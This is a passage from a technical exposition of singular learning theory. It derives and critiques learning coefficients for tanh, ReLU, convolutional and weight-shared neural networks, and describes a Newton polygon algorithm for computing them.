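Suppose the second unit duplicates the first. Let $c$ be the difference between the two input weights and $a$ the output weight of the second unit. The sum of the output weights and the average input weight (weighted by the output weights) must both equal 1. These two conditions give two squares in $K$, which each add 1/2 to the learning coefficient. When both conditions hold, a small difference $c$ changes the output only at second order, by an amount proportional to $a(1-a)c^2$. The rest of $K$ therefore behaves like $a^2c^4$ near $a=0$ and like $c^4$ when both units contribute. Either way it adds 1/4, for a total of 5/4. This is smaller than the total when the second unit is not a duplicate,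 so the learning coefficient is 5/4.

The shopping rule covers the general case, with one unit of budget for each extra hidden unit. For silent units the prices are 1, 3, 5 and so on, as before. For duplicates the relevant Taylor series is the one around the true unit's input weight, where tanh has terms of every order. The true unit's own two weights take care of orders 0 and 1, which leaves prices of 2, 3, 4 and so on. Then $\lambda$ is 1 plus half the number of items bought:

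| Hidden units $H$ | All extra units silent | All extra units duplicates | $\lambda$ of the network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | – | – | 1 |
| 2 | 3/2 | 5/4 | 5/4 |
| 3 | 5/3 | 3/2 | 3/2 |
| 4 | 11/6 | 5/3 | 5/3 |
| 5 | 2 | 11/6 | 11/6 |

These values are exact and come from Aoyagi's 2010 formula. The two middle columns give local coefficients, and the last column gives the smallest local coefficient. Mixing silent units with duplicates never gives a lower value, because each additional unit of the same kind adds no more than the previous one. Kurumadani works through the four-unit network in detail but only at its silent setting, so the 11/6 in that example is a local coefficient, and the network's coefficient is 5/3.

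Duplicates can give the smaller coefficient only with fewer than nine extra units. Their sum, $2+3+4+\cdots$, has a larger first term than the sum for silent units, $1+3+5+\cdots$, which keeps $\lambda$ down, but its later terms grow more slowly. With nine extra units the two arrangements tie at $\lambda=5/2$, because the first three terms of each sum add up to 9. From ten extra units on, the silent arrangement has the smaller coefficient. With 100 extra units, its coefficient is 6, compared with 7.36 for duplicates.

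The crossover between duplicate and silent units depends on the activation function. For $e^x-1$, the exponents for silent units are 1, 2, 3 and so on, always below those for duplicates, so duplicates give the lower learning coefficient at every width. For swish, Kurumadani's bounds for duplicates are lower than or equal to those for silent units for up to 17 extra units.

Silent and duplicate settings give the same predictions, but the difference could matter to someone who inspects the weights to see how the network works. At ordinary sample sizes, though, neither kind of setting clearly dominates the posterior. In the two-unit network, the ratio of the posterior mass near the duplicates to the mass near the silent setting is of order $n^{1/4}/\log n$, which is 2.3 at a million data points. With five units the ratio is of order $n^{1/6}/\log n$, or 0.7 at the same sample size, so the logarithm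 still outweighs the difference in $\lambda$. Constant factors could easily determine which mass is larger in either network.

Widening the network also makes the learner favour the zero function over $\tanh(x)$ more strongly. The difference between their coefficients is 0.5 with one unit, 0.58 with two and 0.73 with five. With 100 units the zero function has $\lambda=5$ and $\tanh(x)$ has 5.97, a difference of 0.97. In a very wide network, using one unit adds almost as much to the coefficient as two ordinary weights do in a regular model. Widening the hidden layer had the opposite effect for linear maps, where it weakened the preference for low rank and finally removed it.

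Aoyagi proves that when the true function has several different units, the local coefficient is a sum of one term for each true unit and its duplicates, plus one term for the silent units. With one input and one output, each true unit without duplicates contributes 1.

### Freezing the first layer

Suppose that we draw the input weights at random and then leave them fixed, so that the network learns only its output weights. The learner now fits a weighted sum of $H$ known curves, $\tanh(b_hx)$, which is ordinary linear regression. If the curves are linearly independent the model is regular, and each output has $H$ weights to learn. With $N$ outputs this gives

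$$\lambda=\frac{HN}{2}.$$

For 100 units and one output, $\lambda$ is 50 when the input weights are random and frozen, compared with 5 when the network learns both layers and so has twice as many weights to learn. As shown earlier, 50 is also the local coefficient of the network that learns both layers, at points where the input weights are nonzero and all different in size. Random input weights almost always meet this condition, and freezing them prevents the learner from moving towards the origin.

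Watanabe gives a short proof that freezing can never lower the expected free energy. For input weights $b$, let $p(D\mid b)$ be the probability that the frozen network gives to the data $D$. The trained network starts from the same prior over $b$, so the probability it gives to the data is the average of $p(D\mid b)$ over that prior. The logarithm is concave, so by Jensen's inequality the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms:

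$$-\log \mathbb E_b\,p(D\mid b)\;\le\;\mathbb E_b\big[-\log p(D\mid b)\big].$$

The left side is the free energy of the trained network, and the right side is the average free energy of the frozen ones. For example, suppose $b$ has two equally likely settings, and the data have probability 0.01 under one and 0.0001 under the other. The free energies are 4.6 and 9.2, with an average of 6.9. The average probability is 0.00505, which gives a free energy of 5.3.

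This inequality holds for every true function, every architecture whose weights split into two groups with independent priors, and every $n$. It compares the trained network with the average frozen one, so some choices of frozen weights could still do better than training. It also doesn't determine which network has the lower generalization error at each $n$. The expected error depends on how much the free energy rises with one more data point, so Watanabe also needs the gap between the two free energies never to shrink as $n$ grows. The learning coefficients don't require this condition, because the gap grows like the difference of the two $\lambda$s times $\log n$. If freezing gave the smaller $\lambda$, the gap would eventually become negative, which the inequality rules out.

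For the specific values, Watanabe also assumes that the inputs are spread uniformly over a cube, the true function is zero, and every weight has a standard normal prior. The calculation further assumes many more hidden units than inputs or outputs, and many more data points than hidden units. The value $HN/2$ holds for any activation that makes the frozen curves linearly independent. The identity activation doesn't make them independent, because with one input they are all multiples of $x$. In that case, $\lambda$ is 1/2 with or without freezing.

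### How much data the comparison needs

With one input, the frozen network may not reach its limiting error of $50/n$ even with many more data points than hidden units. This is because, in Watanabe's derivation, each independent direction in the space of output weights adds $n\nu/(n\nu+1)$ to the effective number of weights, where $\nu$ is the average squared output that a unit step in that direction produces. A direction adds nearly 1 only when $n$ is much larger than $1/\nu$.

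On the interval from $-1$ to 1, polynomials with a few odd powers closely approximate all hundred tanh curves. A bound based on such polynomials shows that at a million data points, at most about ten of the hundred directions count, so the error of the frozen network is at most about $5/n$. If none of the random input weights exceeds 4 in size, which is true of 99% of draws, the last direction starts to count only beyond $10^{60}$ data points.

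The trained network also approaches its limit slowly. According to the calculation with $E(\tau)$, its typical input weights shrink roughly like $n^{-1/40}$, which is still 0.7 at a million data points. So although the learning coefficients of 50 and 5 are correct, an experiment with one input probably won't show a tenfold difference in error.

### Several inputs and outputs

More inputs make the frozen curves less alike, and Watanabe's main example has 100 inputs, 100 outputs and 10,000 hidden units. Freezing the first layer gives $\lambda=10{,}000\cdot100/2=500{,}000$. For the trained network, Watanabe's theorem has the upper bound

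$$\lambda\le\frac M2\left(\frac{2NH^M}{(M-1)!}\right)^{1/(M+1)},$$

which applies to tanh and other odd activations whose Taylor series has every odd term. Putting in the numbers gives 13,737, and Watanabe concludes that training the first layer reduces the error by a factor of about 36.

But Watanabe's proof simplifies the bound in a way that is valid only for sufficiently large $H$, and 10,000 units are far too few when there are 100 inputs. Under the shopping rule, the learner has a budget of $100\cdot10{,}000=1{,}000{,}000$ and first buys all $100\cdot100=10{,}000$ items at price 1, which leaves 990,000. The next price is 3, with 171,700 products of inputs for each output, which is more than enough to use up the budget. The learner buys 330,000 of these items, for a total of 340,000, so $\lambda\le170{,}000$. The bound in the proof before the simplification is also 170,000.

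The simplified formula replaces the stock at each price with a smooth approximation that is accurate only when the learner buys items at very many different prices. Here the learner buys at only two prices, so the figure of 13,737 does not follow from the proof. The proof supports a factor of about 3 rather than 36. That is still a substantial advantage for the trained network, and the true factor could be larger because 170,000 is only an upper bound.

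The theorem is uninformative when there is one output and many inputs, as Watanabe points out. With 100 inputs, one output and 10,000 units, its formula gives 13,125, which is more than the 5,000 for the frozen network. The shopping rule doesn't improve on the frozen network either. Its budget is still a million, which covers all 10,000 items the learner wants, so the rule gives $\lambda\le5{,}000$.

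With $M$ inputs, $N$ outputs and $H$ hidden units, the rule shows an advantage for training only if the average degree of the $H$ lowest-degree monomials in the inputs, counting only odd degrees, exceeds $M/N$. With equal numbers of inputs and outputs, any hidden layer wider than the input is enough. With 100 inputs and one output, the average degree would have to exceed 100, which takes roughly $10^{59}$ hidden units.

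Exact values for small networks suggest that this is not just a weakness of the bound. For two inputs, one output and up to four tanh units, Aoyagi's 2019 values give $\lambda=H/2$, the same as for a frozen first layer, so training the first layer does not change the leading term of the error. With five units, the rule gives at most 7/3 for the trained network, below the 5/2 for the frozen one, so training the first layer gives an advantage as the network gets wider.

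Watanabe aims to test a common account of very wide networks, in which the weights stay so close to their random starting values that learning amounts to regression on fixed features and the singularities stop mattering. The one-input case is a clear counterexample for Bayesian learning, because the ratio of the frozen coefficient to the trained one is about $\sqrt H$, which grows with width. The zero function is the most favourable case for this argument, since every hidden unit is redundant. If the true function is $\tanh(x)$, a frozen network with a finite number of random input weights almost never fits it perfectly. Its error then includes a part that more data cannot remove, and the two learning coefficients no longer describe fits to the same function.

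## ReLU units that are always on or always off

With one input $x$ between $-1$ and 1, a hidden unit with a bias contributes $a\,\mathrm{ReLU}(wx+b)$ to the output, where $\mathrm{ReLU}(t)=\max(0,t)$. If $b>|w|$, the unit is on for every input and contributes the straight line $a(wx+b)$. If $b<-|w|$, it is off for every input and contributes nothing. Otherwise it switches between on and off at $x=-b/w$, inside the input range. If the prior on $w$ and $b$ is uniform between $-2$ and 2, the three cases have prior probabilities 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2.

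If a ReLU unit is off on every input, small changes to its weights do not change the function. *Functional dimension of feedforward ReLU neural networks* (2022) notes that all derivatives with respect to those weights are zero. *Probabilistic bounds on neuron death in deep rectifier networks* (2020) calls such a unit dead. Gradient descent cannot revive a dead unit in the first layer, because the gradient for its weights is zero however badly the network fits. For a Bayesian learner, the weight settings at which the unit is dead form a region of the prior on which the function stays the same.

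### The zero function and a positive line

In the affine model $y=\alpha x+\beta$, the zero function and the line $1+x/2$, which is positive over the whole range, both have $\lambda=1$ because the model is regular with two weights.

Suppose the prior on a single ReLU unit allows only settings where the unit is always on. The unit then computes the zero function only when $a=0$. The loss gap is $a^2$ times a positive function of $w$ and $b$, so $\lambda=1/2$. To compute the line, the unit needs $aw=1/2$ and $ab=1$. These two conditions on three weights leave one free direction, in which $a$ grows while $w$ and $b$ shrink by the same factor, so $\lambda=1$.

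If the unit can also be off, $K$ is exactly zero on at least a quarter of the prior mass. For the zero function, $V(\varepsilon)$ therefore approaches a positive constant as $\varepsilon\to0$, and $\lambda=0$. A unit that is off cannot produce the line, so the line keeps $\lambda=1$. Adding a second unit leaves the line's $\lambda$ at 1, because the second unit can be off or the two units can add up to the line, and the parameters must satisfy two conditions either way.

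| Model | $\lambda$, zero function | $\lambda$, line $1+x/2$ | Prior share near zero relative to the line |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $\alpha x+\beta$ | 1 | 1 | constant |
| One unit, held on | 1/2 | 1 | order $\sqrt n$ |
| Two units, held on | 1 (with $m=2$) | 1 | order $\log n$ |
| One or two units, free to switch | 0 | 1 | order $n$ |

The last column compares the prior probability near each function at the precision that $n$ data points allow. For one free unit with all three weights uniform between $-2$ and 2, the constant is close to 1, so at a million data points the odds favour the zero function by about a million to one. Adding a second unit removes most of this preference if both units are held on, as extra width did for low-rank linear maps. If the units can switch off, the power of $n$ is the same at any width.

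When the true function is zero, one free unit gives any data set at least a quarter of the probability that the true function gives it. Its expected generalization errors therefore sum to at most $\log 4\approx1.39$ over all sample sizes. For the affine model, the sum grows like $\log n$ and is about 13 at a million data points.

It takes very little data to distinguish zero from $1+x/2$, so odds of this size matter only for true functions close to zero. If the true function is $0.1(1+x/2)$, the zero function's average loss is only about 0.0054 per data point higher than the true function's. Using the constants for these priors and replacing the sample loss with the average loss, we find that most of the posterior stays on the switched-off settings until there are about 700 data points, a threshold the affine model doesn't have.

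With ten free units, the prior probability that all of them are off is $4^{-10}$, which adds $10\log4\approx13.9$ to the free energy. This is about the same as the affine model's penalty at a million data points, even though the affine model has $\lambda=1$ and the ReLU model has $\lambda=0$. In deeper layers, the probability that a unit is off can be much smaller. For a unit that receives the outputs of $k$ others in a random network, *Functional dimension of feedforward ReLU neural networks* gives a lower bound of $1/2^{k+1}$ on this probability, which is about $4\times10^{-31}$ for $k=100$.

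### Splitting the inputs into regions

Aoyagi's 2025 theorem gives a general formula for networks with one hidden ReLU layer and no output bias. It works by dividing the input range into regions according to which units are on. The network is affine within each region, so the results for linear networks can be used there.

The theorem first removes every unit that stays at zero for all inputs even when the weights move slightly from their true values. It then divides the remaining units into groups, which are most naturally read as sets of units that are on for the same inputs. Each group counts as a linear network with two weight matrices and an extra input, fixed at 1, whose weights are the biases. The network's $\lambda$ is the sum of the groups' coefficients.

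In the example, a unit that is always on forms a group with two inputs, one hidden unit and one output. The linear formula gives $\lambda=1/2$ when this group has rank 0 (the zero function) and $\lambda=1$ when it has rank 1 (the line). A unit that is always off contributes no group, so the sum is empty and $\lambda=0$. Two units that share the line form one group of rank 1, which also has $\lambda=1$. These values agree with the direct calculation.

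### When a switching point can move

If a unit computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ and its switching point moves from 0 to $s$, its output to the right of both points changes by a constant multiple of $s$. This contributes a term proportional to $s^2$ to the loss gap. A calculation that keeps the regions fixed is wrong only between the two points. That strip has width $|s|$ and the error there is at most of order $|s|$, so it contributes only about $|s|^3$. For small $s$ this is smaller than the $s^2$ term, so the fixed regions give the correct exponent.

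For example, two units can compute $x$ on this range as $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, with both switching at zero. The theorem gives two groups with coefficient 1 each, and their sum, 2, is the correct local coefficient. The same network can also compute $x$ as $(x+1.5)-1.5$, with both units on across the whole range. That setting has local coefficient 1, so about $n$ times as much posterior mass lies near it, up to constants.

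If the units have no biases and the inputs lie in every direction from the origin, no unit with nonzero weights is always on. *SGD Selects Initialization-Dependent Representation in Overparameterized ReLU Networks* (Tsikouras, Pantis and colleagues, 2026) studies this case for a linear true function with Gaussian inputs. It shows that with two hidden units, a perfect fit requires one unit to point along the true direction and the other exactly against it. For $d\ge2$ inputs, each unit must then meet $d$ conditions, so $\lambda=d$. An ordinary linear model has $\lambda=d/2$ for the same function.

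The splitting fails when two units duplicate each other. Let the true function be $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, and let two units produce it together with slopes $\alpha$ and $1-\alpha$, both between 0 and 1. To the right of both switching points, the fit requires the slopes to add up to 1 and the slope-weighted average of the switching points to be 0. The theorem puts both units in one group of rank 1 and gives $\lambda=1$, to which each condition contributes $1/2$.

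But both conditions can hold while the switching points are a distance $|c|$ apart. The output is then too high between them by a triangular bump of base $|c|$ and height $\alpha(1-\alpha)|c|$. With uniform inputs, the bump adds

$$\frac{\alpha^2(1-\alpha)^2|c|^3}{12}$$

to $K$. The share of values of $c$ that keep this below $\varepsilon$ is of order $\varepsilon^{1/3}$, so the local coefficient is $1+\tfrac13=\tfrac43$. (For duplicated tanh units the corresponding term was $c^4$, which added 1/4.)

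The error comes from a step in the proof that replaces the integral over each region with a sum of squared coefficients. The integral and the sum are within constant factors of each other only if the region stays above some fixed positive size. The region between the two switching points shrinks to nothing as the weights approach their true values, and the constant goes to zero with it. Aoyagi defines the regions by the weights but does not account for how they change as the weights change.

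The proof therefore covers networks in which each unit keeps the same on or off state at every input when the weights move slightly. This includes units that are always on or always off, but includes a switching unit only if there is a gap in the inputs around its switching point. Other cases need a separate argument, though the formula may still be right, as it is for a single switching point. The network's global coefficient for $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ is still 1, because the second unit can switch off instead of duplicating the first.

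### A loss that is not analytic

Singular learning theory usually assumes that $K$ is analytic, meaning that a convergent power series describes it near every point. Murfet, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good*, give a one-weight ReLU model that breaks this assumption. The true function is $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, the model is $\mathrm{ReLU}(x-b)$, and inputs are uniform between $-N$ and $N$. Up to a constant factor,

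$$K(b)=\begin{cases}Nb^2-\tfrac23b^3 & \text{if } 0\le b\le N,\\[2pt] Nb^2-\tfrac13b^3 & \text{if } -N\le b\le 0.\end{cases}$$

The first two derivatives agree at $b=0$, but the third jumps from $-2$ to $-4$.

Hironaka's theorem, which brings an analytic $K$ into normal crossing form, does not apply to such a function. Without it, there is no general guarantee that the volume follows a power law with a positive rational exponent, or that the free energy has the usual expansion. Murfet and colleagues therefore call it strictly incorrect to speak of the RLCT of a ReLU network. We can still calculate the volume directly, as in the examples above, but each new case needs its own proof.

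A nontrivial analytic model cannot have $\lambda=0$, because an analytic function that is zero on an open region is zero everywhere. Murfet and colleagues compare the ReLU with an analytic substitute, $t/(1+e^{-100t})$. For the zero function, a unit with this activation has $\lambda=1/2$, whereas a ReLU unit has $\lambda=0$. But at $t=-1$ the substitute outputs about $-4\times10^{-44}$, and distinguishing this from zero would take something like $10^{87}$ data points. The two units therefore behave alike on any realistic data set, and $\lambda=1/2$ describes the substitute poorly there.

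Murfet and colleagues also estimated learning coefficients by sampling for networks with two inputs, five hidden units and 21 weights. For three increasingly complicated true functions, the estimates were 0.526, 0.540 and 0.555 with the ReLU and 0.522, 0.539 and 0.556 with the substitute. They conclude that the ReLU's lack of analyticity is probably not fundamental.

The agreement is weak evidence for that. The third function needs all five units. Each unit must meet three conditions and the output bias must meet one, for a total of 16. Because the five switching lines are distinct, the loss gap is quadratic in all 16 directions, with only smaller corrections from the moving lines, so $\lambda=16/2=8$. Murfet and colleagues mention this figure and infer from their estimates that $K$ is not quadratic there, but it is more likely that the sampling failed.

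Muta and Imaizumi tested their lower bound, which is half the rank of the Hessian, on ReLU networks that compute the zero function. They report that the results do not clearly support the bound. Their proof assumes an analytic loss. In four of their five test settings, some units also have input weights of exactly zero, where the loss has no proper Hessian because of the corner in the ReLU.

### Surplus layers in deep ReLU networks

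The free energy can be bounded above even when the loss is not analytic. *Bayesian Free Energy of Deep ReLU Neural Network in Overparametrized Cases* (Nagayasu and Watanabe, 2023) does this by restricting the integral of $e^{-nK}$ over the prior to a region of parameter space, which cannot increase the integral. If $K$ is below $C/n$ for some constant $C$ on a region with prior volume of order $n^{-\lambda}$, the expected free energy is at most $nS+\lambda\log n$ plus a constant, where $S$ is the entropy of the noise.

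The proof assumes that the true function is itself a ReLU network and that the learner's network is at least as deep, with enough units in every layer. It switches surplus units off by giving them negative incoming weights and biases. Positive biases keep the units in surplus layers on, and these layers pass the signal through almost unchanged. The last layer subtracts the added biases and undoes any mixing of the signals. Only the weights that correspond to the true network then need to be accurate to within about $1/\sqrt n$.

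For bounded or non-negative inputs, the resulting bound on $\lambda$ is half the number of weights in the true network, however many surplus layers the learner has. For example, a true network with ten inputs, five hidden units and one output has 61 weights, including biases. The bound is then 30.5, even if the learner has ten hidden layers of 100 units and 92,101 weights. This bound isn't sharp, because doubling a hidden unit's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights leaves the function unchanged. Accounting for this rescaling in the true network's five hidden units lowers the bound to 28.

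For inputs that are neither bounded nor non-negative, the bound can also grow with the number of surplus units in the first hidden layer, but still not with depth.

A bound that stays constant does not show that depth lowers $\lambda$. Aoyagi extends to ReLU networks the argument that deeper linear networks learn more efficiently, but the ReLU theorem covers only one hidden layer, so we cannot use it to compare depths.

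### Convolutions and skip connections

A convolutional layer applies the same small filter at every position of an image. Nagayasu and Watanabe (2023), in *Free energy of Bayesian Convolutional Neural Network with Skip Connection*, find that surplus convolutional layers do raise their bound. If the last convolutional layer of the true network has $H$ filters of size $3\times3$, each surplus layer adds $\tfrac12(9H+1)H$ to the bound. A later convolution cannot in general undo an earlier one, so the proof makes every surplus layer copy its input, which fixes all the weights involved.

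A skip connection adds the input of a block of layers to the block's output. The surplus layers can then contribute nothing while the signal passes around them, and their weights are free to vary. With skip connections, the bound is half the number of weights in the true network at every depth. (The paper's introduction states the result the wrong way round.)

The experiment testing this used $4\times4$ images with two classes. The true network had two filters, the learners had four, and sampling was by Langevin dynamics. The table gives the test error multiplied by $n$, averaged over ten runs, with the standard error in brackets. Depth follows the paper's convention, under which the true network has depth 2.

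| Depth | Skip connections | Test error times $n$ | Bound on $\lambda$ | Half the number of weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | – | 16.0 (1.9) | 13 | 25 |
| 3 | no | 10.0 (0.9) | 32 | 99 |
| 4 | no | 58.4 (2.3) | 51 | 173 |
| 3 | yes | 11.4 (2.3) | 13 | 99 |
| 4 | yes | 15.6 (1.2) | 13 | 173 |

The error with skip connections stays low, as the theorem predicts. Without them, the error first falls and then rises to about three standard errors above the upper bound. Nagayasu and Watanabe suspect that the sampler had not converged in the larger models, so the experiment gives little support for the claim that the error grows steadily with depth.

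The theorem does not prove that growth either, because both results are upper bounds. The figure of 19 per surplus layer in this experiment is too high. A surplus layer can mix its two filters and add biases, since the fully connected layers after the final averaging can undo both. This frees six weights and lowers the increase to at most 16.

The two bounds also apply to different true functions, because the same true weights compute different functions with and without skip connections. Nagayasu and Watanabe point out that a learner with twice as many filters can represent either function in either architecture. They argue that, for every true function, the network with skip connections eventually has the lower free energy as layers are added. That would require the coefficient without skip connections to keep growing, not just its upper bound.

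## Networks that repeat the same weights in every layer

If a network uses the same weight matrix in every layer, adding a layer adds no weights. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (Sergeant-Perthuis, Tsigaridas and Tsukahara, 2026) gives exact coefficients for small networks of this kind. Two weights, $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, determine the repeated $2\times2$ matrix $W$. Its upper-left entry is $\theta_1+\theta_2$, its lower-right entry is $\theta_2^2$, and both off-diagonal entries are $\theta_1^2$.

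The network multiplies its two inputs by $W$, raises both results to the power $p$, multiplies by $W$ again, and so on, with $L$ multiplications in total. The true function is zero, which the network computes when both weights are zero. The local coefficients at that point are:

| Power $p$ | $L=1$ | $L=2$ | $L=3$ | $L=4$ | $L=5$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 3/28 | 1/20 | 3/124 |
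| 3 | 3/4 | 3/16 | 3/52 | 3/160 | – |
| 4 | 3/4 | 3/20 | 1/28 | – | – |

(A dash marks a run that did not finish within an hour.) All twelve values fit the formula

$$\lambda=\frac{3(p-1)}{4(p^L-1)}.$$

A regular model with two weights has $\lambda=1$. With five layers and $p=2$, $\lambda$ is only 0.024.

### One layer by hand

With one layer the network is the linear map $Wx$, and $K$ behaves like the sum of the squared entries of $W$:

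$$(\theta_1+\theta_2)^2+2\theta_1^4+\theta_2^4 .$$

We replace the coordinate $\theta_2$ with $u=\theta_1+\theta_2$. The last term becomes $(u-\theta_1)^4$, which is at most $8(u^4+\theta_1^4)$. Near the origin $u^4$ is smaller than $u^2$, so the sum lies between two positive multiples of $u^2+\theta_1^4$. The rule for sums of terms in separate weights then gives $\lambda=\tfrac12+\tfrac14=\tfrac34$, with $m=1$.

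### Why depth divides the coefficient

Suppose we multiply every entry of $W$ by a factor $c$. The first layer's output grows by $c$, its $p$th power by $c^p$, and the second layer's output by $c^{1+p}$. After $L$ layers the output has grown by $c^D$, where

$$D=1+p+\dots+p^{L-1}=\frac{p^L-1}{p-1}.$$

For $p=2$, the degree $D$ is 1, 3, 7, 15 and 31 at depths 1 to 5, and the formula gives $\lambda = 3/(4D)$.

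We would expect this if the loss gap at depth $L$ behaved like the $D$th power of the one-layer loss gap $K_1$. The condition $K_1^D<\varepsilon$ is the same as $K_1<\varepsilon^{1/D}$, so the prior share would shrink like $\varepsilon^{3/(4D)}$. The loss gap is never larger than a constant times $K_1^D$, but it could be much smaller, because a nonzero matrix can produce the zero function. For example, the matrix that sends $(x_1,x_2)$ to $(x_2,0)$ gives zero when the network applies it twice.

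Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues report the formula as a pattern in their computed values, without proof, but a short argument proves it for their matrix. If $W$ is invertible, neither the multiplications nor the powers can turn a nonzero input into zero. If $W$ has rank 1, it is a multiple of $vv^\top$ for some vector $v$, because it is symmetric. Every layer's output is then a multiple of $v$, and each further layer introduces the factor $v_1^{p+1}+v_2^{p+1}$. This factor is zero only if $p$ is even and $v_2=-v_1$, which is impossible here because the off-diagonal and lower-right entries of $W$ would have opposite signs, and both are squares.

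So $W=0$ is the only matrix in the family that computes the zero function. The loss gap then has a positive minimum on the matrices of size 1 with these two entries non-negative, and scaling extends this bound to matrices of every size. So $K$ lies between two positive multiples of $K_1^D$, and the formula holds at every depth and for every power, with $m=1$. For the three unfinished runs, it gives 3/484 ($p=3$, $L=5$), 3/340 ($p=4$, $L=4$) and 3/1364 ($p=4$, $L=5$). The local coefficients are also the global ones, since the origin is the only perfect fit.

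The 3/4 is specific to this matrix, but a similar division by $D$ occurs more widely. If the repeated matrix has $q$ freely varying entries and the network has no biases, the same scaling gives $\lambda\le q/(2D)$ for the zero function. For example, a $2\times2$ matrix with four free entries gives $\lambda\le2/D$.

### How much of the fall comes from repetition

Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues suggest that the repeated weights are the likely reason why $\lambda$ falls. But the activation $x^p$ also lowers $\lambda$, and a network with one weight per layer lets us separate the two effects. If the layers share a weight $w$, the network computes $w^D x^{p^{L-1}}$, and the zero function has $\lambda=1/(2D)$, as for any power of a single weight. If every layer has its own weight, the coefficient of $x^{p^{L-1}}$ is

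$$w_L\,w_{L-1}^{\,p}\,w_{L-2}^{\,p^2}\cdots w_1^{\,p^{L-1}} .$$

This is a normal crossing, and the first layer's weight has the highest power, so $\lambda=1/(2p^{L-1})$.

| Depth $L$ | Linear, separate | Linear, repeated | Squares, separate | Squares, repeated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/6 |
| 3 | 1/2 | 1/6 | 1/8 | 1/14 |
| 4 | 1/2 | 1/8 | 1/16 | 1/30 |
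| 5 | 1/2 | 1/10 | 1/32 | 1/62 |

Repeating the same weights in every layer of a linear network lowers the learning coefficient $\lambda$ of the zero map. With one weight per layer, $\lambda$ stays at 1/2 if the weights are separate, but falls to zero as $1/(2L)$ if all $L$ layers share the same weight. For $2\times2$ matrices, a result of Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi gives $\lambda = 3/2$ from depth 2 onwards when the matrices are separate, whereas $\lambda$ is at most $2/L$ when one matrix is repeated.

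When the activation is a square, $\lambda$ falls towards zero as depth grows, whether or not the layers share their weights. Sharing them lowers $\lambda$ further, but only by about half at depth 5. In these one-weight networks, sharing reduces the coefficient by less than a fraction $1/p$, which is less than a quarter for $p=4$.

Larger matrices behave similarly. Kurumadani's bound for the zero function is $2/p$ for two separate $2\times2$ matrices with activation $x^p$ between them, and $2/(p+1)$ when the same matrix is used twice. If each layer of the network studied by Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues had its own $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, shrinking the first matrix alone would give $\lambda\le 3/(4p^{L-1})$, so most of the fall in their table would occur even without repeated weights.

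Repeating weights can still matter in trained networks. *When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?* (2026) trained transformers of effective depth 12 whose layers shared from one to twelve sets of weights. At constant width, separate weights seemed to help slightly. Among models with equal numbers of weights, the one with twelve sets did worst on inputs longer than those in training. On the harder of two tasks, built on the group $A_5$, models with three or more sets failed in all nine runs, while models that repeated one set learned the task. This comparison does not test whether the learning coefficient explains the results, because the models with more sets also had narrower layers.

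### Only the zero function stays the same

For $p=2$, the network computes linear functions at depth 1, quadratic functions at depth 2 and polynomials of degree 16 at depth 5. No nonzero function belongs to two of these classes, so the fall of $\lambda$ with depth does not mean that depth makes any nonzero function simpler. In the one-weight network, every nonzero function has $\lambda=1/2$ at every depth.

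The preference for zero over the other functions in the same class does grow with depth. At depth 5 with squares, a repeated weight of 0.5 gives an output coefficient of $0.5^{31}$, or about $5\times10^{-10}$. If $w$ is uniform between $-1$ and 1, 80% of the prior gives a coefficient within 0.001 of zero, compared with 0.1% at depth 1. A million data points give a precision of roughly 0.001, so if the true function is zero, the evidence is about 800 times larger at depth 5 than at depth 1. Further layers could increase it by at most another factor of 1.25 at this precision, because the share of the prior cannot exceed 100%.

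### Reading λ off a Newton polygon

Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues first replace $K$ with a polynomial in the two weights, the sum of the squared coefficients of the network's output. Their algorithm then draws the polynomial's Newton polygon. Each term $x^ay^b$ becomes a point $(a,b)$ in the plane, and the polygon is the smallest convex region that contains these points and everything above and to the right of them. The diagonal $a=b$ enters the region at some point $(\delta,\delta)$. In suitable coordinates, $\lambda=1/\delta$.

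Even for one layer, the polygon gives the wrong value, $\lambda=1$, in the original weights. The lowest terms of $K$, $\theta_1^2+2\theta_1\theta_2+\theta_2^2$, have exponents on the line $a+b=2$, which the diagonal crosses at $(1,1)$. These terms form the square $(\theta_1+\theta_2)^2$, so they cancel along the line $\theta_2=-\theta_1$, where $K$ is much smaller than an estimate from the polygon. In the coordinates $\theta_1$ and $u$, the lowest terms are $u^2$ and $3\theta_1^4$, with exponents at $(0,2)$ and $(4,0)$. The diagonal crosses the edge between these points at $(4/3,4/3)$, which gives the correct value, $\lambda=1/\delta=3/4$.

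The algorithm finds such changes of coordinates as follows:

1. Find the edge that the diagonal crosses, and factor the terms on it.
2. If no factor $(y-bx^k)^m$ has a multiplicity $m$ greater than $\delta$, return $1/\delta$.
3. Otherwise replace $y$ with $y+bx^k$, redraw the polygon and repeat. (The roles of $x$ and $y$ may be exchanged.)

In the one-layer example the factor is $(\theta_1+\theta_2)^2$, so $m=2$ and $\delta=1$. At most one factor on an edge can have a multiplicity this large, so $b$ is rational whenever the polynomial has rational coefficients, and the computer can do all the arithmetic exactly. Lin's earlier Newton polygon method does not cover polynomials that need this step.

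*Log-canonical thresholds in real and complex dimension 2* (Collins, 2017) proves that suitable coordinates always exist for two variables, and that they can be reached by subtracting a power series in one variable from the other. But the series may be infinite. For example, $(y-x-xy)^2$ is zero along the curve $y=x+x^2+x^3+\dots$. Each substitution removes one term of the series, and the polygons give 1, 3/4, 2/3, 5/8 and so on, never reaching the true value of 1/2.

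Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues add a stopping rule. If the polynomial has degree $d_x$ in $x$ and $d_y$ in $y$, any two different solution curves $y=\varphi(x)$ must separate before the power $(d_y+\tfrac12)d_x$. If a factor of multiplicity $m>\delta$ remains at that point, it represents a single curve repeated $m$ times, and $\lambda=1/m$. In the example, the limit is 5 and $m=2$, so the algorithm returns 1/2.

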